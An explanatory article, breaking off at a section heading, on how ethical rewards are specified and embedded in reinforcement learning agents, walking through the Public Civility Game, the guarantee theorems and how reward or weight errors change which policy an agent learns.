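# Guarantees of ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning and errors in the ethical reward

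## How is an ethical reward written for a learning agent?

Machine ethics studies how to build artificial agents whose behaviour is morally acceptable. A growing part of the field uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and over many rounds it settles on the behaviour that collects the most reward. One way to get ethical behaviour is to add a second reward, which rises with good conduct and falls with bad, to the ordinary reward for doing the job. The agent then learns from the total.

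It is hard to know how large the ethical reward has to be. If it is too small, the agent does better by ignoring it. Designers typically picked a size, trained the agent and checked how it behaved. Since 2020 a group in Barcelona, chiefly Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan A. Rodriguez-Aguilar, has worked on replacing that check with a proof that, under stated conditions, an agent that learns the best policy in a suitably modified environment will behave ethically. However, the proof starts from an ethical reward that somebody has already written, so a mistake in that reward carries over into the behaviour the proof certifies.

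### The Public Civility Game

The group's standard example is a game that *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced. Two agents, one on the left and one on the right, cross a small grid towards their own destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's way. Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), lists three things the left agent can do: throw the garbage away at once, which may hurt the other agent; wait until the other agent is no longer nearby and push the garbage gently aside; or take the garbage to the nearest bin.

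A *state* is the situation at one moment, which in this game means the cells that the two agents and the garbage occupy. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The 2020 version has six actions, since the agent can either move or push, and do either forwards, to the left or to the right. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, such as "wait until the way is clear, then push" or "always push forwards". A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which one state follows another and the reward for each step. In the 2020 game both agents learn. The later papers mostly use a version where only the left agent learns, and the right agent has a fixed behaviour and is mathematically part of the environment.

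To compare policies, one needs a single score for a whole walk. The score is not a plain total, because rewards that arrive later count for less. A number γ between 0 and 1, the *discount factor*, sets how much less:

expected return = average of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The formula takes an average because chance can affect what happens, such as whether the other agent is in the way. With γ = 0.7, which the group uses for this game, the second reward is multiplied by 0.7, the third by 0.49 and the fourth by about 0.34. An *optimal* policy is one with the highest expected return.

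The left agent's task is to reach its goal quickly. Its *individual reward*, which covers the task but not ethics, is 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step before that. This reward doesn't depend on what happens to the other agent, and the quickest way past the garbage is to throw it at the other agent, so an agent that learns well from this reward will learn to do so.

### Specifying the reward and embedding it

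Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, divide the repair into two steps. In the first, *reward specification*, somebody turns ethical knowledge into reward. The result is a *multi-objective MDP*, an MDP in which each step returns a list of numbers instead of one: the individual reward, which the authors write R0, and alongside it the ethical rewards. In the second step, *ethical embedding*, the designer folds the list back into one number. The individual reward stays as it is, and the designer multiplies the ethical reward by an *ethical weight* and adds the product:

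combined reward = individual reward + weight × ethical reward

The agent then learns from the combined reward alone. It can use any ordinary learning algorithm, even a simple one such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state.

A toy calculation in Rodríguez Soto's thesis illustrates the second step. Arriving fast brings an individual reward of 10 and arriving late brings 5. Taking the garbage to the bin brings an ethical reward of 1 but makes the agent late, while throwing it at the other agent brings an ethical reward of −1 and lets the agent arrive fast. If w is the weight on the ethical reward, taking the garbage to the bin has the higher total reward when 5 + w > 10 − w, that is, when w > 2.5. A designer can calculate this before training instead of trying a bonus and seeing what happens. Real environments have far more policies to compare,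 so finding the weight takes an algorithm, but it solves inequalities of the same kind.

Rodríguez Soto gives practical reasons for changing the environment rather than the agent's learning algorithm. An agent that has to handle several rewards needs a more complicated algorithm, and the designer may not control the algorithm, for instance when the agent belongs to somebody else. The method has since spread to settings with several learners. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) summarises the multi-agent version, which also has ethical embedding as its second step, and illustrates it with a variation of the Gathering Game, a test environment.

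Specifying the ethical reward requires someone to decide what counts as good conduct, whereas embedding it is a mathematical problem with a checkable answer. The 2021 method takes the ethical reward as an input, so this decision must already have been made.

### Why norms and praise are separate

The ethical reward has two parts. The *normative reward* is never positive and penalises violations of norms. The *evaluative reward* is never negative and rewards praiseworthy actions. The reason for having two parts comes from moral philosophy, though a single scale from bad to good might look simpler.

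Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that classical theories of right action classified every action as required, forbidden, or permitted because it is neither good nor bad. In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers such as J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm drew attention to *supererogatory* actions, which are good to do but which nobody has a duty to do. Charity is the usual example. If such actions exist, whether an action is required and whether it is good are different questions, and a single list of duties is not enough to settle both. Norms set the minimum, and praise covers good actions beyond it.

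The 2020 experiments by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give some idea of what each part contributes. They trained both agents with Q-learning in three versions of the game, 300 times for each version. With the individual reward alone, an agent got hurt in 63 per cent of episodes, and the garbage ended up in a bin in only 13 per cent. When the designers added a norm, a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent, the violence stopped completely. The garbage reached a bin in 45 per cent of episodes and ended up at the side of the path in another 45, as one would expect when the reward favoured neither. When they also added praise, a reward of 10 for binning, the garbage reached a bin every time, though the agents took an average of 4.08 time steps per trip, against 3.68 with the individual reward alone. The world is very small and the designers chose numbers they knew to be large enough,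 so the result is more an illustration than a test.

The opposite failure, praise without regard for norms, is the one the authors say they had in mind in 2021. An agent that collects points for good deeds might pile up enough of them to make a few violations worthwhile. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rule this out in their definition of the target. A policy counts as an *ethical policy* only if it reaches the best attainable normative return and the best attainable evaluative return, both at once, so extra praise cannot buy off a violation. (Among the ethical policies, the one they want the agent to learn is the *ethical-optimal* policy, which does best on the individual reward.)

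Despite this separation, the embedding gives the two ethical rewards the same weight in the sum, and the agent receives one number in which a penalty and a bonus can cancel. Maximising this sum still leads to the right behaviour because the theorem assumes that some policy can maximise both ethical rewards at once.

### The 2022 recipe

The 2021 paper has no general method for writing the ethical reward, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues supplied one in 2022. Their method starts from explicit statements instead of using the popular alternative, in which the agent infers the reward from watching people. They object to that alternative because people's behaviour reveals their habits, which may not be ethical, and because an agent that learns from behaviour has no explicit representation of any particular norm. An explicit representation matters when a norm allows no exceptions. For example,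 a robot sent to buy an object should never decide to steal it, even if its training data include many shoplifters.

The input to the recipe is a moral value, such as civility, defined by a finite set of norms and an evaluation function. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges one action. The evaluation function gives actions a score from −1 (the action strongly demotes the moral value) to 1 (it strongly promotes it). The norms must not contradict each other, and they must be consistent with the scores. An action that a norm prohibits must score below zero, and an action that a norm obliges must score zero or more. Genuine moral dilemmas are set aside, based on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that where there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would.

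For civility the pair is very short. One norm prohibits hitting the other agent with the garbage. Binning scores 1, and hitting scores −1.

The recipe turns the pair into rewards as follows.

- **Normative reward.** Each norm contributes −1 whenever the agent violates it and 0 otherwise. A violation means performing an action that the norm prohibits, or performing any other action when one that the norm obliges is available. The normative reward for a step is the sum over all norms.
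- **Evaluative reward.** An action with a positive score earns that score. Every other action earns 0. In symbols, the evaluative reward is max(0, score).
- **Ethical reward.** This is the normative reward plus the evaluative reward, with equal importance for each.

Under these definitions, the agent is penalised at every step on which it could fulfil an obligation but does something else, so a three-step delay loses it three points. Permissions never generate any reward. Every violation carries the same penalty, whether the norm forbids assault or queue-jumping. The 2020 version of the definition allowed each norm its own penalty, but the 2022 version does not.

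Oddly, negative scores have no effect on the agent's reward. Suppose no norm prohibits leaving garbage in the middle of a pavement, but the designer considers it rather bad and scores it −0.5. The normative reward is 0 because no norm applies, and the evaluative reward is max(0, −0.5), which is also 0. The agent therefore receives the same ethical reward as for taking an ordinary step. A prohibited action incurs a penalty of 1 whether its score is −1 or −0.01. This design is deliberate, at least for actions that are blameworthy but permitted, and is meant to avoid restricting the agent's choices any further.

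This choice is also convenient because the designer needs to score only the actions that deserve praise and write norms only for those that morality forbids or requires. All other actions get zero by default, and in a large environment that is nearly all of them. Actions the designer judged harmless therefore get the same reward as actions the designer never considered.

### The 2021 rewards and the three policies

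The 2021 version of the game has the same structure with larger numbers. The individual reward is 20 at the goal and −1 otherwise. The normative reward is −10 if the left agent throws the garbage at the right agent, and the evaluative reward is +10 if it pushes the garbage into the bin. Both are 0 at all other times.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute which policies can be optimal for some ethical weight and find three. The returns below are from the initial state.

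| Policy | What the left agent does | Individual return | Normative return | Evaluative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the garbage away regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 |
| Regimented | Obeys the norm against hitting, and does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical | Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 |

The authors do not state the discount factor behind these figures, but 0.7, the one in the 2020 and 2022 papers, reproduces all of them. The Unethical policy takes three steps at −1 and then collects 20 on the fourth:

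−1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67

The Regimented policy reaches the goal one step later, which is consistent with an agent that waits for the other to pass, and the same sum then gives 2.27. The Ethical policy takes one more step again, which gives 0.59. The penalty of 10 falls on the first step, so it is not discounted. The reward of 10 for binning arrives on the fifth step, where it is worth 10 × 0.7⁴, or about 2.4.

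Discounting has a surprisingly large effect here. Without it, the three policies score nearly the same on the individual task, at 17, 16 and 15 points. With it, the agent that bins the garbage gets about an eighth of the individual return of the one that throws it. The designer specified a penalty and a bonus of the same size, but the penalty is about four times as large in expected return, only because the two arrive at different times. The specified sizes are therefore a poor guide to how strongly each reward will influence the agent, and nobody would notice this from the specification alone.

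The 2022 paper uses the same game with a penalty and a bonus of size 1, as the recipe prescribes, and prints a different table of returns. The two tables do not combine, and a weight that is sufficient for the 2021 rewards is about ten times too small for the 2022 ones. (Readers who go to the 2022 paper should know that its passage on the learning run slips back into the 2021 figures.)

### The specified standard and the intended standard

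An ethical policy here is one that does as well as possible on the normative and evaluative rewards. The 2021 paper describes it as a policy that "adheres to the specification of the ethical objective". A proof needs some definition, and this one is legitimate, but it separates two standards that ordinary speech treats as one. The *specified standard* is the ethics that the designer wrote down, and the *intended standard* is the ethics that the designer, or the society that has to live with the agent, meant.

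In 2020 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues called their formal object the "signature" of a moral value, to show that they wanted only a workable model and were not trying to capture moral values in all their richness. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues borrowed the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between the ethical challenge of deciding which moral theory to build into machines and the technical challenge of building it in, and said they would work on the technical one. They also proved that an agent that maximises only the ethical reward produced by their method behaves ethically with respect to the moral value. The theorem takes that moral value, including its norms and scores, as given.

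The intended standard is harder to pin down, partly because it can differ between places and partly because people leave so much of it unsaid. The 2022 paper gives the example of abortion, which many Western European countries do not regard as blameworthy and other countries prohibit. *MORAL* (2022), which presents a method for learning social norms from expert demonstrations, says that people who state a goal assume the agent will follow the usual norms, and that those norms are "missing in manually engineered reward functions". It adds that learning rewards from data does not settle which values an agent ought to have.

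The two standards can differ even in the civility game. Its specification has one prohibition, hitting the other agent, and one praiseworthy act, using the bin. Under the 2022 definition, the agent may throw the garbage aside as long as nobody gets hurt. Littering then counts only as a missed chance for praise, not as a wrong, though many people who care about civility would say that not littering was the whole point.

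## What exactly does the guarantee of ethical behaviour prove?

The guarantee, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021, is that a large enough ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical by the specified standard. The proof is short and needs little more than a comparison of fractions, but the definitions and conditions take more care.

### Ethical and ethical-optimal policies

Write I(π), N(π) and E(π) for the expected individual, normative and evaluative returns of a policy π. In these symbols, an ethical policy satisfies two equations:

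N(π) = the highest normative return of any policy

E(π) = the highest evaluative return of any policy

An ethical-optimal policy satisfies these equations and has the highest I(π) among the policies that do. The equations must hold from every state, including states the agent rarely reaches. There may be several ethical-optimal policies, but all have the same three returns.

This definition is demanding. The Regimented policy in the Public Civility Game hurts nobody and breaks no norm, but it counts as unethical because it earns no praise for using the bin. This is awkward for the framework, which has a separate evaluative reward because some good acts are not duties. An agent fails the definition if it could do such an act but doesn't, just as it would if it hit somebody. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues granted that their definition can seem too restrictive, but asked readers to treat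 it as a requirement of the guarantee, much as game theorists assume that players always maximise their utility.

In another respect the 2021 definition is lax, because it can count a policy as ethical when the highest attainable normative return is below zero. Suppose a robot has a duty to help an injured person and a duty to raise the alarm, but can do only one thing at a time. If it loses a point for each omission, as in the 2022 recipe, it loses a point whichever it does first. Under the 2021 equations, a policy that loses as little as possible can still count as ethical, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe an ethical policy in words as one that "abides to all the norms". The 2022 version requires N(π) to be 0, so by that definition no policy in the robot's situation is ethical.

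### The 2021 theorem and its proof

The theorem has one explicit condition, that at least one ethical policy exists (the existence condition). The paper connects this condition with the philosophical maxim "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The theorem is as follows.

*If an ethical policy exists, there is a positive weight w for which every optimal policy of the combined reward R0 + w·(RN + RE) is ethical-optimal.*

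The conference paper only sketches the proof. The full proof, which has four steps, is in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the same work by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar.

1. Count the policies. The environment has finitely many states and actions, so there are finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Ten states with six actions each already allow 6¹⁰ of them, or about 60 million, but that is still a finite number. The authors can leave out policies that choose at random, because some deterministic policy is always among the best.
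2. Compare one unethical policy ρ with an ethical-optimal policy π\*. The unethical policy may do better at the task. Call that advantage, I(ρ) − I(π\*), the *temptation*. On the ethical side π\* reaches both maxima and ρ misses at least one, so ρ has a lower total ethical return. Call the difference the *shortfall*. Then π\* has the higher combined return whenever w × shortfall > temptation, that is, whenever w > temptation ÷ shortfall.
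3. Take the largest of these thresholds. Each unethical policy has one, and a finite set of numbers has a largest member. With w above it, every unethical policy loses to π\*, and raising w further never brings any of them back.
4. Settle the contest among the ethical policies. Some policy has to be optimal, and by now only ethical ones are left. They all have the same ethical return, so the weight adds the same amount to each, and the individual return decides between them. The winners are the ethical-optimal policies.

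(Temptation and shortfall are labels for quantities that the authors leave unnamed.)

Step 2 relies on the existence condition, because without a policy that reaches both maxima, ρ has nothing to fall short of in the required way. Step 3 relies on finiteness. A robot with a continuous speed control, for example, can break a speed limit by smaller and smaller margins. If the shortfall shrinks faster than the temptation, the thresholds grow without bound, and no single weight is large enough for all of them.

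Strictly speaking, the comparison in step 2 is made state by state. A policy must be optimal from every state to count as optimal, so it is eliminated if another policy does better from even one state. The general method in the conference paper therefore requires the inequality to hold in every state, but its worked example checks only the initial state. That is enough if the agent always starts there, but the check must also cover any other state where the agent might start.

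### The thresholds 0.24 and 0.7

In the Civility Game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the Unethical policy is optimal for weights w up to 0.24, the Regimented policy from 0.24 to 0.7, and the Ethical policy from 0.7 upwards. These ranges follow from each policy's three returns, which combine to 4.67 − 10w for the Unethical policy, 2.27 for the Regimented policy at any weight, and 0.59 + 2.4w for the Ethical policy.

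| Ethical weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 2.27 | 0.59 |
| 0.24 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.7 | −2.33 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1 | −5.33 | 2.27 | 2.99 |

At 0.24 and at 0.7 two policies tie, which is why the weight has to be strictly above 0.7. The authors suggest 0.71.

The threshold from step 2 of the proof is, surprisingly, more than twice as high for the harmless Regimented policy as for the violent Unethical one. The Unethical policy has a temptation of 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08 and a shortfall of 12.4, so the Ethical policy overtakes it at a weight of only 0.33. The Regimented policy has a smaller temptation, 1.68, but its shortfall is just 2.4, so its threshold is 0.7. A designer who tried a weight of 0.5 and watched for violence would see none, and might stop there with an agent that never uses the bin.

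The threshold weight of 0.7 comes from a one-step delay in the game. On the timing that reproduces the published returns, the Regimented agent arrives on its fifth step and collects 20. The Ethical agent uses that step on the bin, loses 1 point, and collects its 20 a step later, when the discount factor of 0.7 has reduced it to 14. It gives up 7 points for a bonus of 10, so the threshold is 7 ÷ 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same timing, it would give up 3 points, and the threshold would fall to 0.3. The weight therefore depends on how heavily the designer discounts later rewards, which has nothing to do with civility.

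The workshop version of the game has different returns. There the Unethical policy has a normative return of −5, and the returns of the Regimented policy are what an agent would get if it used the bin half the time. The lower threshold moves to 0.52, but the upper one is still 0.7, because the temptation and the shortfall of the Regimented policy have both halved. (For larger environments the authors find the minimal weight with convex-hull methods, which pick out the policies that are optimal for at least one weight.)

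### The 2022 theorems

The 2021 theorem starts from rewards. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues started one stage earlier, from a moral value, and proved two results that both require the existence condition.

By the *soundness* theorem, every policy that maximises the ethical reward alone is ethical with respect to the moral value. This follows because such a policy maximises N + E, and if some policy maximises both N and E at once, then any policy that maximises their sum must also maximise both.

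The *completeness* theorem guarantees that, for any moral value and any finite environment that satisfies the condition, the algorithm returns a modified environment in which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. The proof differs a little from that of the 2021 theorem. It gives the ethical reward a weight of w and the individual reward a weight of 1 − w, then compares the ethical-optimal policy with each more profitable unethical policy as w rises. The ethical-optimal policy's lead in weighted reward is negative at w = 0 and positive at w = 1, and it changes linearly, so it crosses zero exactly once. When w is above the highest of these crossing points, the ethical-optimal policy is ahead of every unethical policy. In the 2021 version of the Civility Game that point is w = 0.7 ÷ 1.7, so the ethical reward needs more than about 41 per cent of the total weight.

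"Any moral value" is meant literally, so the theorems can also apply to harmful values. Suppose a designer, maliciously or through a sign error, prohibits using the bin, with a score of −1, and gives hitting the other agent with garbage a score of 1. This inverted version of civility still meets the recipe's consistency requirements, because its only norm contradicts no other and the prohibited action scores below zero. As long as an ethical policy exists in the formal sense, the soundness theorem still holds, and an agent that throws garbage at others counts as ethical.

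The 2021 proof also does not depend on the ethical meaning of the rewards. It does not require normative rewards to be negative or evaluative rewards to be positive, and it would hold for any two rewards that one policy can maximise together, so all of the ethical content comes from the designer's input.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. Knoks and Slavkovik ask what words such as "right" and "good" could refer to in a reinforcement-learning system, and find that the natural reference point is the policy that maximises the moral reward. Calling an agent's behaviour moral then means that it is close to that policy. Their example is Cake or Death, a toy problem by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman, in which an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them, and can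 ask. The "true ethical utility function" gives 1 for baking in one of the two possible states and 3 for killing three people in the other. Abel and colleagues think the sensible policy is to ask first and then do whatever the answer favours. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, on this setup, killing the three people is the morally best act in the state that rewards it. They allow that the example may be a joke, but a system that takes its ethics from a reward function could not tell whether it was.

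Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues are open about these limits. In 2021 they wrote, "we assume that we already have a reward specification". In 2022 they again chose to "focus on the technical challenge", although later in the same paper they present their formal definition of a moral value as an approach to the ethical challenge as well. The definition gives people a form in which to write down a moral theory, but somebody still has to choose the theory.

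### A test of the existence condition

The theorems apply only to environments in which an ethical policy exists, so a designer needs to know whether one does. The papers assume this condition without giving a way to check it, but a test follows from the definitions.

No policy has a higher normative return than the maximum of N, or a higher evaluative return than the maximum of E. So for every policy

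N(π) + E(π) ≤ max N + max E

The two sides are equal only if the policy reaches both maxima, which is the definition of an ethical policy. An ethical policy therefore exists exactly when

max (N + E) = max N + max E

from every state. (One policy can maximise the sum from all states at once, so if the equality holds everywhere, that policy is ethical everywhere.) Under the stricter 2022 definition the test is simpler still. N is never positive, and an ethical policy must have N = 0, so the condition is max (N + E) = max E.

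The test only requires solving the environment three times as an ordinary single-reward problem, once for the normative reward, once for the evaluative reward and once for their sum. It does not use the individual reward. Computing the convex hull takes longer, by the paper's estimate on the order of n·log n times as long as solving one such problem, where n is the number of policies in the hull.

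In the Civility Game, the highest normative return from the initial state is 0 and the highest evaluative return is 2.4. The Ethical policy's summed ethical return is 2.4, the sum of these two maxima, so the game meets the condition from that state.

Suppose a robot without money passes a bakery stall on its way to three hungry people. A norm prohibits stealing, with a penalty of 1, and giving somebody bread has a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.7. If the robot steals three loaves on its first step and hands them out on the next three, its evaluative return is 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 1.533 and its normative return is −1. If it walks past, both returns are 0. The best evaluative return is 1.533 and the best normative return is 0, but the best sum a single policy can reach is 0.533. The test fails because this is less than the sum of the two best returns, and the difference of 1 is the penalty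 for theft. Neither policy is ethical, because stealing breaks the norm and walking past forgoes the reward for giving bread.

The sum still has a maximum, but the robot reaches it by stealing. The violation incurs a penalty of 1, while the praise brings a reward of 1.533. Raising the ethical weight, the theorem's remedy, now makes the problem worse. At a low weight the robot might hurry past the stall to finish its own task, but at a high enough weight it steals no matter how much its task suffers. The definition of an ethical policy rules out trading a violation for praise, but the agent only maximises the sum.

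Even when no ethical policy exists, the agent doesn't always commit a violation. With one hungry person, for example, the praise is worth 0.7, less than the penalty, so the robot leaves the bread alone, as most people would want. Whether the agent commits a violation depends on the sizes of the rewards and on when they arrive.

The condition is also easier to break than "ought implies can" suggests. Suppose the robot has money, but buying bread takes one step longer than stealing it. The robot can then be both honest and generous, but its honest gifts arrive a step later. Discounting cuts their return from 1.533 to 1.073, so only a policy that steals reaches the evaluative maximum, and no ethical policy exists under the definition. Any violation that brings the best possible praise forward by a single step breaks the condition, because the definition requires the exact maximum of both returns.

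The published algorithms don't check for this. They look for the policy with the highest summed ethical return and treat it as ethical-optimal, which is correct when the condition holds. When it fails, the procedure can still produce a weight and a modified environment, with no indication in the output that the theorem doesn't apply.

### The guarantee as a conditional

Written out in full, the guarantee is an "if … then" statement with four premises:

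1. The ethical reward is right, so that doing best on it amounts to behaving ethically.
2. The model is right. It is finite, and its states, actions and transition probabilities match the world in which the agent acts.
3. An ethical policy exists.
4. The agent learns an optimal policy.

If all four premises are true, the agent behaves ethically. If the ethical reward is wrong but the other three premises are true, the agent follows the specified standard, which is all the mathematics proves.

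The premise about the model covers the states and transition probabilities as well as the map. Rewards in this framework depend on the current state and action, and policies are assumed to be fixed rules from states to actions. A norm such as "return what you borrowed" therefore works only if the state records the borrowing. Expected returns also depend on the transition probabilities. In the Civility Game, the other agent moves forward in a fixed way, apart from a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start. If the other agent behaved differently in practice, the returns would change, and so might the weight that the learning agent needs.

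Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that their guarantee requires a learning algorithm that can find the optimal policy. Q-learning can do this if it trains for long enough, and in the 2022 demonstration the agent learned the Ethical policy within 5,000 rounds of training. That worked because the game is small enough for the program to store a table with an estimate for every action in every state. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that this would take too much memory and time in large environments. Practitioners therefore replace the table with a neural network, but training can then become very unstable, partly because the network learns from targets based on its own changing output. Methods for reducing this instability don't restore the proof that the agent finds the optimal policy.

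How much it matters if the agent gets only close to the optimum depends on the weight, w. In the 2021 game the Ethical policy leads the Regimented one by 2.4 × (w − 0.7). At the suggested weight of 0.71 this lead is 0.024, on a total of about 2.29, so an agent that ended up 1 per cent short of the best return would be close to indifferent between using the bin and not using it. At a weight of 2 the lead is about 3.1, and a small error in learning would do no harm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues nevertheless aim for the smallest sufficient weight, in order to intrude as little as possible on the agent's learning, as they explain in the workshop paper. This makes sense if the agent learns perfectly, but otherwise it leaves almost no margin for error.

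The guarantee also applies only to the policy at the end of training. During training, the agent tries things out and learns from the penalty for throwing garbage at someone only after it has done so, which is harmless in a simulation.

Finally, the conclusion concerns expected returns, which are averages. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that averages are the wrong measure in ethics, since good conduct in one episode does nothing for a creature harmed in another. They trained agents in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, and compared several methods, including a weighted sum of rewards, the family to which they assign the 2021 work. The methods were indistinguishable in average return and average violations. But at matched average return, agents trained on a weighted sum committed about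 2.2 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, compared with about 1.04 for agents trained to stay within a budget of one violation per episode.

Their agents still committed violations, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because they tried a fixed set of weights instead of computing a sufficient one. Under the strict 2022 definition, violations can't go unnoticed in an average. Penalties are never positive, so they average zero only if the probability of incurring one is zero. Violations can go unnoticed under the 2021 definition when the best attainable normative return is below zero, because two policies with the same average can then spread their violations very differently. The same problem applies to any agent that has learned only approximately.

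### From the specified standard to the intended one

A designer wants to know whether the agent will meet the intended standard. In this section, the *certified* policies are those that are optimal for the combined reward. The theorem's conclusion applies to the intended standard only if every certified policy meets that standard.

This is a weaker requirement than a perfect specification. The designer can leave things out, or include a pointless norm against whistling, as long as the certified policies remain acceptable. But every certified policy must be acceptable, because all ethical-optimal policies have the same returns and the agent may learn any of them. For example, if two routes to the goal are equally fast and one crosses a flower bed that the designer forgot to mention, the agent may learn either.

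Whether the demand is met depends on the environment as well as the specification. The Civility Game has no norm against littering. With a bin on the street, this omission does no harm, because the certified policy takes the garbage to the bin anyway. Without the bin, and with the same rewards, no praise is available. Every policy that never hits the other agent is then ethical, and the ethical-optimal policy is the fastest of these. The existence condition still holds and the proof is still valid, but the certified agent pushes the garbage aside and leaves it there.

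## Does it matter if violations are weighted wrongly?

The designer of an ethical reward must assign a number to every violation and every good deed, and there is no agreed way to find the right numbers. Many errors in these numbers don't change what the certified agent does. Errors do matter when every available policy breaks some norm, when good deeds compete for the agent's time, or when someone changes the rewards but keeps the old ethical weight.

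### Errors that the embedding corrects

An error of overall scale is the easiest to deal with. If a designer makes the whole ethical reward ten times too small, an ethical weight ten times as large restores the combined reward exactly, and the algorithm that computes the weight will find it. In 2021 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used rewards of size 10 in the Civility Game and needed a weight above 0.7. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used rewards of size 1 and needed a weight above 7. (The lower threshold, where the Unethical policy stops being optimal, went from 0.24 to 5.2 instead of 2.4, because the 2022 table also gives two of the policies different returns.)

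The correction works only if somebody recomputes the weight. With the 2022 returns and the 2021 weight of 0.71, the agent gets 4.3 for throwing garbage at people and 0.8 for using the bin. The 2022 paper's account of its learning run contains 2021 figures, which shows that the two sets are easy to mix up.

The relative weight of norms and praise also doesn't matter under the theorem's conditions, because doubling one of the two rewards doesn't change which policies maximise it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can therefore give both rewards the same weight without losing generality.

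The penalties for individual norms need a little more care. Let p₁ be the penalty for breaking norm 1 and D₁(π) the expected number of times policy π breaks it, discounted in the same way as the rewards. Then

N(π) = −(p₁·D₁(π) + p₂·D₂(π) + …)

If some policy breaks no norm, the highest normative return is 0, and a policy reaches it only if every D is 0. Any positive penalties therefore give the same set of ethical policies, and the same ones among them do best on the individual task. For example, a designer could penalise queue-jumping more than assault, and the certified agent would still do neither.

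The size of the penalty can matter when the environment doesn't meet the existence condition. The bakery robot's environment doesn't meet it, and the robot steals the bread when the penalty for theft is 1 point but would leave it alone if the penalty were 2.

### A penalty ten times too small

Suppose the designer of the 2021 game sets the penalty for hitting the other agent at 1 instead of 10, and the same three policies are still the only candidates. The Unethical policy then has a combined return of 4.67 − w, and the Ethical policy has 0.59 + 2.4w, as before. The Ethical policy has the higher return when 3.4w > 4.08, so the weight w has to exceed 1.2 instead of 0.7. Above 1.2, the certified behaviour is the same as before.

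| Penalty for hitting | Weight the Ethical policy needs | Best policy if the weight stays at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | Ethical |
| 5 | 0.70 | Ethical |
| 2 | 0.93 | Unethical |
| 1 | 1.20 | Unethical |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | Unethical |

Halving the penalty does not change the required weight, because beating the harmless Regimented policy still takes a larger weight than beating the Unethical policy. Once the penalty drops below about 3.4, the Unethical policy takes the larger weight to beat. The required weight then rises as the penalty shrinks, and if the designer keeps the weight at 0.71, the agent throws garbage at people.

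A large weight protects against this kind of mistake. At a weight of 2, the praise for using the bin is worth 4.8, which is more than the 4.08 that the Unethical policy gains on the task, so the Ethical policy scores higher however small the penalty is. The smallest weight that works, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer, is the most sensitive to errors in the rewards.

### When every policy breaks a norm

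A larger weight doesn't help if the agent can't avoid a violation. Suppose a delivery robot has only two routes. Route A crosses a playground full of children, which breaks norm 1 once. Route B crosses two private lawns, which breaks norm 2 twice. With a penalty of 1 for each violation and no discounting, the total penalty is 1 for route A and 2 for route B. The highest attainable normative return is therefore −1, and only route A achieves it.

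Under the 2021 definition, route A is then the ethical policy. The existence condition holds because neither route earns praise, so by the theorem there is a weight that makes the robot drive through the playground, no matter how much faster the lawns would be. But if crossing the playground is really five times as bad as crossing a lawn, the violations add up to 5 on route A and still 2 on route B, so the robot should take the lawns. The designer doesn't need to set the ratio to exactly 5, but it must be above 2 for the robot to choose correctly.

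The 2022 recipe gives every violation a penalty of 1, so it can't express such a ratio. Under the stricter 2022 definition, however, neither route counts as ethical, so the theorem doesn't apply. Offering no guarantee seems better when the result depends entirely on the weights. But the algorithm doesn't check whether an ethical route exists and would still return an environment that rewards route A. A designer can catch this by checking whether the selected policy's normative return, which the algorithm has already computed, is 0.

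Even correct severities can lead to the wrong choice once penalties are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.7, the penalties for two lawns on the first two steps add up to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. If the playground comes on the fifth step, its penalty of 5 shrinks to 5 × 0.7⁴, or about 1.2, so the robot chooses the playground. A designer who wants severity alone to decide would have to scale the penalties to cancel the discounting, or choose a discount factor close to 1.

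Stuart Russell's argument for setting moral dilemmas aside covers only genuine dilemmas, and the choice between the playground and the lawns isn't one. Nearly everybody would choose the lawns, and the robot gets it wrong only because of the penalties.

### Two duties at once
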